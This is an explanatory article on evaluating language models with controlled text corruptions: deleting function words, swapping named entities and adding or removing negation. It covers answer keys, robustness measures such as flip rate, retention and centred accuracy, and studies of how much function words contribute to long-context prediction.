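# Testing language models by deleting function words, swapping entities and changing negation

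## What a controlled corruption is and what the right answer becomes

A controlled corruption is a change made to a text by a fixed rule to show how a language model's output depends on that text. A researcher runs the model on the original and altered versions and compares the answers. Three common corruptions are deleting small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", replacing one name with another, and adding or removing a negation.

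Comparing a model's answers on the original and altered text means little until someone has worked out the correct answer for the altered text. That answer may be the same as before or different. If it is different, a model that keeps giving the old answer has failed, even if it looks stable.

### What a language model does with its context

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, called the context. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. For example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" is likely and "of" is not. To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English most tokens correspond roughly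 to a word.

Question answering works the same way. The context holds a passage and a question, and the model's answer is a probable continuation. Right answers tend to be probable because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, and developers add hundreds of thousands more later in training.

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that rely on an operation called attention. For each token, attention gives a weight to every token in the available context and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A "not" can therefore change what the network computes at the word "damaged" just after it.

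Many of the older experiments used BERT (2018) and its variant RoBERTa (2019), transformers that predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Researchers usually fine-tuned these models (trained them further on examples of one task) before testing them.

### Function words, entities and negation cues

Function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs) mainly carry grammar. Content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs) carry most of what a sentence is about. English has few function words and rarely gains a new one, yet they make up about half the words in ordinary text.

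Programs that delete function words usually work from a stop-word list, a fixed list of frequent words. Such lists predate language models, and nobody designed them to protect meaning. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, traces them to document retrieval in the 1950s, when Hans Peter Luhn of IBM argued that very common words are of little use for telling documents apart. Dropping them also cut the size of the stored files by 30 to 50 percent. As an example of lost meaning, Dickinson cites the US Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause and its separate Privileges or Immunities Clause, which have the same name once a program deletes "and" and "or".

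There is no standard stop word list either. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists ranging from 24 to 988 words. Of the 2,066 distinct words, 807 appeared on only one list, and only 64 appeared on more than four-fifths of the lists. Most of the lists include "not".

A named entity is a particular person, place, organisation or date, such as "Mayor Lind", "Arden" or "1987". An entity swap replaces one of these with another of the same type. A negation cue is a word or affix that negates, such as "not", "never", "no" or the "un-" of "undamaged". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) treats negation by affix as one kind of cue. "Not" is a negation cue and, on most lists, also a stop word, and this overlap causes considerable trouble.

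### The bridge at Arden

A short invented passage is enough to show how the changes differ.

> The bridge at Arden was opened by Mayor Lind in 1987. It was not damaged in the flood.

Two questions go with it: who opened the bridge, and was it damaged?

| Change | Text after the change | Who opened it? | Was it damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The bridge at Arden was opened by Mayor Lind in 1987. It was not damaged in the flood. | Lind | No |
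| Deleting stop words | bridge Arden opened Mayor Lind 1987. damaged flood. | Lind | Yes |
| Renaming Arden throughout | The bridge at Corley was opened by Mayor Lind in 1987. It was not damaged in the flood. | Lind | No |
| Replacing Lind with Berg | The bridge at Arden was opened by Mayor Berg in 1987. It was not damaged in the flood. | Berg | No |
| Deleting only "not" | The bridge at Arden was opened by Mayor Lind in 1987. It was damaged in the flood. | Lind | Yes |

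Stop-word deletion removes ten of the eighteen words, and an ordinary stop-word list is enough to do this. The list in *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of literary style in language models, contains every deleted word ("the", "at", "was", "by", "in", "it" and "not").

The first answer is still recoverable, but only because we know that mayors open bridges. The word "by", which marked Lind as the opener, is gone. When either party could play either role, the same deletion can reverse them. "Berg was criticised by Lind" becomes "Berg criticised Lind", which is grammatical but has the roles the wrong way round. So stop-word deletion can change an answer even when the text contains no negation.

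The second answer flips to "yes" because the only words left on the subject are "damaged flood". This entry in the table is debatable. The surviving words support "yes" for a reader who knows nothing of the deletion, but a reader who knew that a program had stripped the stop words would have to reply that the answer is no longer clear from the text, since the program might have removed a "not".

Small differences in wording and software change whether deleting stop words removes a negation. If the passage had "wasn't damaged", a program that matches whole words against the widely used SMART list, which the textbook chapter *Chapter 3 Stop words* examines, would delete the negation because the list includes "wasn't". But many tools first split "wasn't" into "was" and "n't". Nothman and colleagues found "n't" only on the list from CoreNLP, a language-processing toolkit, so the negation would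 stay with most other lists. If the passage had "undamaged" instead, the negation would stay with practically any list.

### Label-preserving and label-changing corruptions

Researchers call the correct answer to a test item its label. A corruption is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and label-changing if a different answer becomes correct. Renaming Arden preserves the label for both questions. Replacing Lind with Berg changes it only for the first question, and deleting "not" changes it only for the second.

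Whether a change is label-changing depends on the question. Renaming Arden would be label-changing if the question were "Where is the bridge?" If the question mentioned "the bridge at Arden", the researcher would have to rename Arden there too, or the question would no longer match the passage.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) defines a robust system as one that performs well both when a change should leave the output alone and when the output should reflect the change. This is broader than the everyday sense of "robust", which covers only output that stays the same under disturbance. When the answer to a question is "Lind", a robust model still gives that answer after Arden is renamed. If it still answers "Lind" after Berg has taken Lind's place, it has ignored the text. A program that always printed "Lind" would pass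 every label-preserving test of that question, so such tests cannot show on their own that a model uses the passage.

The answer key also needs to be checked against the altered text. If a researcher deletes stop words from a whole dataset but keeps the original answers, a model that answers "yes" to the second bridge question is marked wrong, even though the altered text points to "yes". A model that answers "no" gets credit for an answer the text no longer supports.

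The same reasoning applies to natural language inference (NLI), which many of the experiments use. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. With the bridge passage as premise, "Lind opened the bridge" is an entailment, "The flood damaged the bridge" is a contradiction, and "The bridge is made of steel" is left open. Deleting "not" from the premise turns the contradiction into an entailment. Changing Lind to Berg in both premise and hypothesis keeps the first pair an entailment, but changing the name only in the premise removes the entailment.

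### Reading an answer and recalling one

The people and places in the bridge passage are invented so that a model can't answer from facts it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin use the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" to show how a language model answers without a passage. A model learns many facts during the long first stage of training, when it predicts the next word over an enormous collection of text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

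Parametric knowledge can distort a corruption test in two ways. If the passage is about Darwin, the model may still answer "Darwin" after a researcher deletes half or all of the text. This doesn't show that the model tolerates missing words, because it may never have needed them. If the researcher instead edits the passage to say that Alfred Wallace wrote the book, "Darwin" is true of the world but wrong about the passage. A fair test has to make clear which of the two the question is about, because that determines whether "Darwin" is a mistake. The model has no stored answer about Mayor Lind, so apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer comes from the context.

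### Where the tests came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from CheckList, a testing method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. They borrowed from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where the tester checks how two outputs relate, so doesn't need a known right answer for each input. In an invariance test, the change preserves the label, and the prediction should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the change has a known effect, and the prediction should be consistent with it. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the sentiment score more positive.

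One task was to decide whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. Changing a name in both questions should not change the verdict, but fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa failed this test in 11.8 and 9.4 percent of cases. Changing the name in only one question makes the questions different, and the models missed this in 35.1 and 30.1 percent of cases. Both models scored about 91 percent on the ordinary test data, yet they failed to change a verdict when they should have more often than they changed one when they shouldn't have. This comparison is rough, because a changed verdict in the first test counted as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. The failure rate was higher for negation. A larger BERT model, which its developers had fine-tuned for reading comprehension, named the wrong person 67.5 percent of the time when given pairs such as "Aaron is not a writer.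 Rebecca is."

Those models are now several generations old. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) has since adapted CheckList's edits to large language models. Negation has remained a weak point. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often answer negated questions wrongly even though they contain components that process negation correctly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases.

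*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on changes that alter the label. Experts, mostly the dataset's creators, wrote close variants x′ of a test item x, each with its own correct label y′, usually different from the label of x. The item and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. For example, a set might contain the bridge passage with and without "not", each paired with the question of whether the bridge was damaged. A model that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 50 percent on this set and a consistency of zero.

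Gardner and colleagues tested one strong model on each of ten datasets, and all ten models scored lower on the edited items, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The largest decrease was on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, where the model got every item in a set right only 39 percent of the time. The researchers also took the tests for four of the datasets themselves and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the models' losses. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one because a handful of variants cannot cover every similar text on which the model might fail.

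Moradi and Samwald wrote fourteen kinds of automatic edits, from typing errors to word deletion and negation, and applied them to test data for five tasks. Texts with typing errors did not need checking by hand. In a study with 20 participants, 94 percent of the texts with these and similar small errors remained understandable and kept their meaning. But annotators had to check each text changed by deletion, negation or synonym replacement, which took about a minute per text, and either correct the label or discard the item.

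Their negation results also show how much the effect on the correct label depends on the task. In one dataset, the model classifies questions by the type of thing they ask for. "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" still asks for a planet, and BERT's score fell only slightly, from 90.4 to 89.1. On film reviews, where a "not" can turn praise into complaint, it fell from 92.2 to 84.6, even with labels the annotators had checked.

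Participants in the same study judged a mixed batch of deletions, synonym replacements, negations and reorderings. On average, they found that 39 percent of the texts still fitted the old label, 12 percent needed a new one and 49 percent no longer made sense. The deletions removed random words, including content words, so the 49 percent figure is probably too high for stop-word deletion, which leaves the nouns and main verbs in place.

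## How degradation is measured

A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls in an acceptable way as its input gets worse. For language models, "degrades gracefully" has at least three meanings, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Graceful degradation most commonly means that a model's score falls smoothly, without a sudden drop, as the dose (the share of the context that a researcher corrupts) rises. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines a model's Collapse Point as the lowest dose level at which accuracy is below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on unaltered text. This threshold works for the paper's arithmetic problems, where a guess is almost never right, but it works badly for yes/no questions. A model that scores 60 percent on unaltered text would have to fall below 48 percent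 to reach its Collapse Point. Since guessing scores about 50 percent, the model could lose all its ability to answer the questions without reaching it. A smooth average can also hide sudden failures. If ten answers each go wrong abruptly, but at ten different doses, their average can still fall steadily.

Others mean that the loss is no larger than the missing information warrants, since no reader could be expected to give an answer that the passage no longer contains. The amount of deleted text is a poor guide to how large a loss is warranted. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted one word class at a time from MNLI, a large collection of NLI pairs, and tested BERT on the result. Deleting 32,921 determiners ("the", "a", "this") lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while deleting 17,639 adverbs lowered it by 11.3. Standard tagging schemes class "not" as an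 adverb, so some of the larger loss may come from pairs whose correct answer changed when "not" was deleted but whose answer key stayed the same.

Character counts are no better at showing whether an edit changes the answer. Golsefid measures the size of an edit as 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Renaming Arden in the bridge passage scores 0.04 and deleting "not" scores 0.02, although only the deletion reverses an answer. Golsefid applies the formula to edits that keep the answer and checks meaning separately. The formula would be misleading outside that setting.

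Under the third meaning, a model should become less confident or decline to answer as the text gets worse, rather than keep making confident mistakes. This doesn't happen reliably. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) reports that "I don't know" answers from MedGemma, a model that answers questions about medical images, peaked at 13.3 percent when random letters replaced half of the eligible characters in the prompt. At three quarters, they fell to 9.4 percent while accuracy rose from 43.8 to 53.1 percent, so abstention didn't track the amount of damage.

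### When the correct answer changes

None of these three meanings applies unchanged to a label-changing corruption. If a researcher replaces Lind with Berg, the passage still names the opener as clearly as before, so missing information can't excuse a mistake and hesitation deserves no credit. Smoothness is also the wrong goal, because a single "not" reverses the answer. The measure should be whether the model changes its answer to the new correct one, "Berg". A change from "Lind" to "Arden" would still be wrong.

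*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls a model fickle when its answer changes but the correct answer doesn't, and obstinate when the correct answer changes but the model's doesn't. To make BERT less fickle, the researchers trained it on NLI pairs with randomly substituted synonyms. The share of right answers that an attacker could overturn with synonyms fell from 36 to 11 percent. But the share of cases in which BERT kept its answer after an antonym was substituted rose from 56 to 63 percent, and for RoBERTa from 56 to 67 percent.

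These are old models, and substituting an antonym doesn't always change the correct label, so the obstinacy figures are probably somewhat too high. Those problems don't as easily explain the direction of the change. Training the models to withstand harmless edits had partly made them insensitive to edits in general, and a test using only label-preserving edits would have shown only the improvement.

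### Five measures from one experiment

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 NLI items with three possible labels, deletes some words in a way that keeps every label, and runs the model again. The invented results are:

- a = 60 items right both times
- b = 30 items right before and wrong after
- c = 2 items wrong before and right after
- d = 8 items wrong both times, 3 of them with a different wrong label after the deletion

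The clean score is therefore 90 percent and the corrupted score 62 percent.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean score − corrupted score | 28 points |
| Flip rate | items with a changed answer / all items | 35% |
| Fooled rate | b / (a + b) | 33% |
| Pair consistency | a / all items | 60% |
| Retention (R) | 100 × (corrupted score − chance) / (clean score − chance) | 51% |

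The accuracy drop can be smaller than the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change after the edit. Newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones, and a change from one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy. The flip rate should be near zero when the edit preserves the correct label and high when the edit changes it. In the second case, a high rate isn't enough to show that the model handled the edit correctly, because it also counts changes to a wrong label.

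*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) uses the fooled rate, which excludes items the model initially got wrong. An earlier version of the study divided by all runs but described the result as a share of the initially correct ones. In the example, this mistake would turn 33 percent into 30, and it matters more for a weaker model.

Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gets both the original and the edited item right. Gardner and colleagues applied the same idea to whole contrast sets. If accuracy is 90 percent on the original items and 62 percent on the edited ones, consistency could be anywhere from 52 to 62 percent, so a researcher has to keep the results for each item to calculate it. Of the five measures, pair consistency is the most useful for edits that change the correct answer, with each item scored against its own answer.

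Retention (R) is the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 62 percent on a three-label task, where guessing gives 33.3 percent, goes from 56.7 points above chance to 28.7, so R is 28.7 / 56.7, or about 51 percent. Dividing 62 by 90 would give 69 percent, but that includes points the model could have earned by guessing. With two labels, chance is 50 percent and the same scores give an R of 30 percent. An R of 100 percent means no loss, 0 means accuracy fell to chance, and a negative R means the model did worse than guessing.

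Correcting for chance can show a large difference between similar drops in accuracy. In the 2021 experiments by Talman and colleagues, deleting nouns lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 13.9 points, from 83.7 to 69.8 percent. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the third part of ANLI, a harder collection of NLI pairs, by 12.0 points, from 44.4 to 32.4 percent. R is about 72 for BERT but about −8 for RoBERTa, which is no better than guessing. RoBERTa's R is also much less stable, because the model started only 11 points above chance and a single point of accuracy therefore moves R by 9.

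R also helps when scores are in different units. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, repeated the deletions on eight tasks. Without nouns, RoBERTa lost 15.0 points on MNLI and 46.3 on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The MNLI drop is in accuracy and the CoLA drop is in a correlation multiplied by 100, so they can't be compared directly. Even R would not fix the CoLA figure, because deleting the nouns from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, and a model that correctly labels it ungrammatical is marked wrong under the original answer key.

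### Centred accuracy

Damaged text can push a model toward one label. Raw accuracy then reflects both the loss of information about each item and the general drift toward that label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, remove the drift by computing centred accuracy.

The table below shows invented scores for four items with corrupted text. A higher score means the model assigns the label a higher probability. The number in brackets is the score after centring.

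| Correct label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Raw choice | Centred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 (+2) | 5 (0) | 1 (−1) | Neutral | Entailment |
| Neutral | 1 (−1) | 6 (+1) | 1 (−1) | Neutral | Neutral |
| Contradiction | 1 (−1) | 4 (−1) | 3 (+1) | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Entailment | 2 (0) | 5 (0) | 3 (+1) | Neutral | Contradiction |
| *Mean score* | *2* | *5* | *2* | | |

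1. Take the highest score in each row. The model chooses "neutral" every time and gets one item of four right.
2. Average each column. The means are 2, 5 and 2, so "neutral" has a head start of 3 on every item.
3. Subtract the column mean from each score in that column.
4. Take the highest score in each row again. Three of the four choices are now right.

The scores did contain information about the individual items, but the preference for "neutral" had hidden it. The fourth item stays wrong because its highest score is for the wrong label even after that preference is removed. In a real case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was tested on MNLI with the nouns removed, and it kept 22 percent of its above-chance performance when measured by raw accuracy and 49 percent when measured by centred accuracy.

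Centring doesn't use the correct labels, but it relies on them being fairly evenly spread. If nearly all the items really were neutral, the high mean score for "neutral" would reflect the data, and subtracting it would reduce accuracy. Centring also requires the model's scores, which some commercial services don't return. It corrects only a constant preference, so it doesn't help when a model responds to each negated question with its answer to the original, because that answer differs from item to item.

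As a check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. With two labels, this is the probability that a label gets a higher score on a random item where it is correct than on a random item where it is incorrect. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and doesn't change if a constant is added to all the scores.

### Dose curves and the zero-dose control

A dose curve plots the score against the amount of corruption, which researchers define in different ways. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) measure it as the percentage of eligible tokens that they corrupt. They exclude the answer choices and the words that contain the answer, so 50 percent corruption affects less than half of the whole prompt.

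Accuracy can fall steadily as more of the text is altered, as it did in some experiments with deleted, replaced and misspelled words, or it can fall and then partly recover. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words at eleven rates and asked models to find the lines missing from a copy of a document. They removed the same lines at every rate so that the underlying task stayed equally difficult. The scores of Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku fell to a minimum at moderate rates and partly recovered when a space separated every letter from the next. A test with only clean and fully fragmented text would have missed this minimum.

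The levels also have to be degrees of the same thing. In Golsefid's test, the five levels in the family of unanswerable questions are five different types of question, and level five contains questions with impossible premises. All the models did poorly on level five, so anyone who averaged this family with the others could mistake the low scores for a sudden drop in performance as degradation increases.

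The requested dose is the amount of editing the experimenter specified, and the applied dose is the amount the program carried out. The two differ whenever a text contains nothing for a rule to edit. For example, a number-swapping rule can't change a text without numbers. When Fasolino's number-swapping rule was set to alter three passages, it altered all three in only 6 percent of cases. Counting unedited texts as corrupted makes the measured effect too small. Golsefid therefore classifies each altered problem by the level it measurably reached, so an edit intended for level three may be counted at level two.

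Sorting texts by applied dose creates a smaller problem, because texts that accept many edits are full of names or numbers and may be harder or easier for other reasons. The safest comparison uses the same items at every dose.

A zero-dose control runs the whole corruption procedure with nothing changed. It reveals faults in the procedure and shows how often answers differ by chance. Fasolino's earlier version set the number of passages to corrupt as max(1, ⌊kp⌋), where k is the number of passages and p the requested share. This formula can't give zero, so the supposedly clean baseline contained one corrupted passage. In the repaired version, the program confirmed that the two prompts were byte-identical. The wording of the answers still matched in only 88.4 percent of the 147 runs, because the model's word selection was slightly random. Without such a control, a researcher who counted every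 difference in wording as a flip would have attributed some of these chance differences to the corruption.

### Paired tests and resampling

Because the same items appear in both conditions, a significance test should compare them item by item. McNemar's test uses only b and c, the counts of items whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the corruption has no effect, each of these items is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

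Fasolino's faulty baseline had b = 14 and c = 1. In 15 fair coin tosses, the probability of a split at least this lopsided in either direction is about 0.001 (32 of 32,768 possible outcomes). A reviewer thought the imbalance too large for random noise and asked for a search, which found the fault. The genuine zero-dose control had b = 1 and c = 0, which is no evidence of any effect.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for a score or a retention figure. They draw items at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the test set. They then recompute the measure on that sample. After repeating this a thousand times or more, they take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

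Fasolino generated 1,911 answers from only 37 questions. Repeated runs of the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so resampling single answers would make the confidence interval much too narrow. Fasolino therefore resampled whole questions. For the same reason, each original in a contrast set should be resampled together with all its variants.

### What a human reader can still recover

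An R of 51 percent could mean that the model did badly or that the text had become unanswerable. The most direct way to find out is to give the corrupted text to people. Suppose readers score 95 percent on the clean items and 80 percent on the corrupted ones, an R of about 76 percent. The model, at 51 percent, then lost more accuracy than the corruption made unavoidable. If the readers' R is 20 percent instead, the model is getting answers from something people can't use or don't notice, such as facts it learned in training or a shortcut (a surface cue in the dataset that gives away the label).

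Few studies have collected a human baseline for altered text. The most relevant one for function words is *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), which examined 20 questions from each dataset that a baseline model had answered correctly, to see whether the altered passage still offered a reasonable basis for the answer. With only content words left, more questions were judged solvable than the model answered correctly. When the words were shuffled or the vocabulary anonymised, the model answered more questions correctly than were judged solvable. So on those questions, deleting function words left most answers recoverable, and at least some of the model's errors were avoidable. However, the samples are small, and judging that a question is solvable is easier than solving it.

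*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) had two NLI experts label 200 MNLI pairs whose words had been shuffled. The experts did only a little better than chance. The researchers had chosen only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly. The result therefore shows that the model could label pairs that experts could not, but it doesn't measure the model's advantage on shuffled text in general.

The evidence that people struggle to understand sentences with the nouns deleted is weaker than it sounds. Talman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such sentences make very little sense to people, and gave convincing examples but no human labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later had fourteen volunteers label their new items, but showed them the intact versions. Participants in Moradi and Samwald's study read altered texts, but they judged whether the original label still fitted. Readers who are shown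 a label may find support for it that they would not have found otherwise.

A better baseline would give readers only the altered text, let them answer "can't tell", use several readers per item and choose items without regard to what any model got right. The readers' answers could then replace the old answer key. This baseline would still not be a strict upper limit, because a model may be better than a person at guessing missing words. In the 2022 experiments by Talman and colleagues, RoBERTa correctly filled in a missing noun 14.7 percent of the time when all the other nouns had also been removed, compared with 34.1 percent when the rest of the sentence was intact. Ablated information estimates the loss from how much worse a model predicts the text that follows, so it needs no readers, but the estimate depends on the model used.

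### Scoring errors

Many automatic scorers look for a keyword. If someone edits a passage to put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the model answers "Madrid, not Paris", a search for "Paris" wrongly counts this as giving the tower's real location. The error affects some corruptions more than others, because inserting "never" into a passage leaves the keyword in place, while an entity swap removes it. Fasolino's revised scorer first checks whether the model declined to answer, then extracts the yes or no from answers to yes/no questions, and accepts a keyword only if it isn't negated.

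As in the Darwin example, "Madrid" is wrong only if the question is about the world rather than the passage. Fasolino studies an attacker who plants falsehoods, so "Madrid" counts as a failure in that setting.

Scores based on word overlap are also unreliable for negation. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. If the reference is "damaged" and the model answers "not damaged", these shares are one half and one, and F1 is 0.67. Garg and Beck count an F1 of 0.5 or more as a success in some of their analyses. That threshold is reasonable for their label-preserving corruptions, but on a negation test it would count "not damaged" as correct.

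Abstentions need to be counted separately from right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong on clean text, then gets 40 right and 10 wrong on corrupted text and abstains on the other 50. If abstentions count as errors, its accuracy has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. Among the questions it answered, accuracy has risen from 60 to 80 percent. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how many of the 50 were still answerable, which can only be determined by checking the altered text. Golsefid counts a refusal as correct if the question has become unanswerable and as a failure if it is still answerable.

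Counting every abstention as safe is also a mistake. An older measure by Fasolino counted abstentions as supported by the evidence, so the rate of unsupported answers fell as the model abstained more, even if its other answers were no better. An abstention can also repeat the falsehood. Among the answers that repeated a planted value, 57.6 percent also included a statement that the information was insufficient.

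## Deleting function words from long context

Suppose the bridge passage opens a long article and a language model is predicting a word 400 tokens later. The names "Arden" and "Lind" may come up again, so having them in context helps the model. The words "at", "by" and "the" are less obviously useful at that distance.

Most of the experiments on this question measure how well the model predicts the text that actually comes next, instead of asking it questions. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 5 percent has a loss of about 3.00. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 3.00 gives a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words.

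### Deleting words only at test time

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied the LSTM, a type of network common before transformers that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained it on ordinary text and altered the context only during testing. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average, and context beyond that lowered perplexity by only about 1 percent.

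In the deletion test, the model read 300 tokens of *Wall Street Journal* text with the last five left intact. Deleting every content word from the rest raised perplexity by about 65 percent, while deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17 percent. Deleting every function word raised it by about 15 percent, roughly as much as deleting that many random words. When the last 20 tokens, about one sentence, were left intact instead, only the content words still mattered.

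Every word that wasn't a noun, verb, adjective or adverb counted as a function word, so "not", which is an adverb, probably survived the deletion in most cases.

Word order also mattered only in nearby text. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back did not change the loss, but replacing it with unrelated text did. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the LSTM kept only rough information about the topic of the distant text.

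The larger increases may overstate how much information the deleted words carried. The model had never seen text without function words, so the strange input may have made its predictions worse even if the missing words held nothing it needed. The researchers acknowledged this and called their losses upper bounds, since a model trained on such text would probably do better. This is less of a problem for the result on distant function words, because if deleting them barely affects even an unprepared model, they can't have been worth much to it. But a 15 percent increase could come mostly from lost information, mostly from the strangeness of the input, or from any mixture of the two.

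An experiment on images shows how large the second part can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image classifier that got 76.68 percent of test images right. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the images had survived, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

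### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied the same remedy to text. They trained a separate model for each alteration of the context instead of altering the context of an already trained model.

Their measure comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Classical information theory puts no limit on the reader's computing power, so an encrypted message can hold a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, even though a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Usable information is the part that a particular class of predictors can extract. To measure how much usable information a context holds, one trains a model without the context and another with it, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's.

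O'Connor and Andreas wanted to know which features of the context supply this benefit, so they added a third model. They call a deliberate removal an ablation, and define the ablated information as

A = (loss with ablated context − loss with full context) / (loss without the extra context − loss with full context)

The denominator is what the extra context is worth when it is intact, and the numerator is how much of that worth the ablation destroys. Here is an example with invented losses:

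| Extra context given to the model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| Text without function words | 3.02 | 20.5 |
| None | 3.10 | 22.2 |

The extra text lowers the loss by 0.10. Deleting its function words raises the loss by 0.02, so A = 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 percent. The other 80 percent is similar to retention, but the baseline is the model without the extra context instead of guessing.

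Formally, each loss is the lowest that any model of the given class could reach. Nobody can compute that minimum, so the researchers trained a model for each condition and used its loss on text it hadn't seen, averaged over two random starting points.

All the models used the architecture of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. O'Connor and Andreas trained them from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from Wikipedia. Each model with ablated context received 512 tokens of altered text, a separator, and then up to 512 tokens of intact text. When an ablation deleted words, the remaining words were joined without gaps, and padding filled the start of the window.

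The experiment has a mid-range condition, with up to 256 tokens of intact text between the alteration and the predicted word, and a long-range condition, with between 256 and 512. The sentence the model is completing is therefore nearly always intact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can manage without function words in that sentence.

### What the retrained models lost

At mid range, keeping only the nouns removed 20 percent of the usable information, while keeping nouns and verbs removed 13 percent. With only its nouns, the bridge passage would become something like "bridge Arden Mayor Lind flood".

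Those deletions also remove adjectives and adverbs. A model that keeps these as well should in principle lose no more than 13 percent of the benefit of the extra text, so by this measure function words account for at most that share. Even that figure may be too high, because O'Connor and Andreas counted numbers and punctuation marks as function words. For example, the deletion removes "61" from their sample sentence about a 61-year-old man.

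At long range, a model given only the content words predicted the text slightly better than one given all the words. The paper reports an improvement for several of the deletions, including the one that leaves only nouns. Function words can't carry negative information, because a perfect learner could ignore them. The researchers suggest that the improvement reflects less overfitting, which is when a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't help with new text. A context with fewer words has fewer such details to learn. Their full-context model's perplexity was about 11 percent higher on new text than on the training text.

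They tried to exploit the effect by filling the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back. Usable information rose by 0.2 percent at mid range and fell by 0.6 percent at long range. This is consistent with the overfitting explanation but doesn't establish it. If that explanation is right, the benefit of deletion probably also lowers the mid-range figures, so 13 and 20 percent are somewhat too small. A model trained on far more text would overfit less and might not improve with deletion at all.

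Distant text isn't just a bag of words, though. The table shows what other changes removed.

| Change to the 512 distant tokens | Removed at mid range | Removed at long range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word groups across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
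| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Use the 512 tokens before them instead | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling all the words removes 84 percent of the long-range benefit even though every function word is still there, while deleting all the function words and keeping the content words in order removes none of it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from which content words are near each other, such as "Mayor" and "Lind", and less of it from the function words that express how they are related. Topic alone doesn't explain the benefit, because older text from the same article is a poor substitute.

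The paper's abstract overstates its results. According to the abstract, shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything but nouns each remove less than 15 percent of the usable information, at both mid and long range. In the body, keeping only nouns removes 20 percent at mid range, and shuffling within sentences removes 55 percent at long range. The body's figures are the ones to use. Readers who know only the abstract will underestimate the importance of word order in particular.

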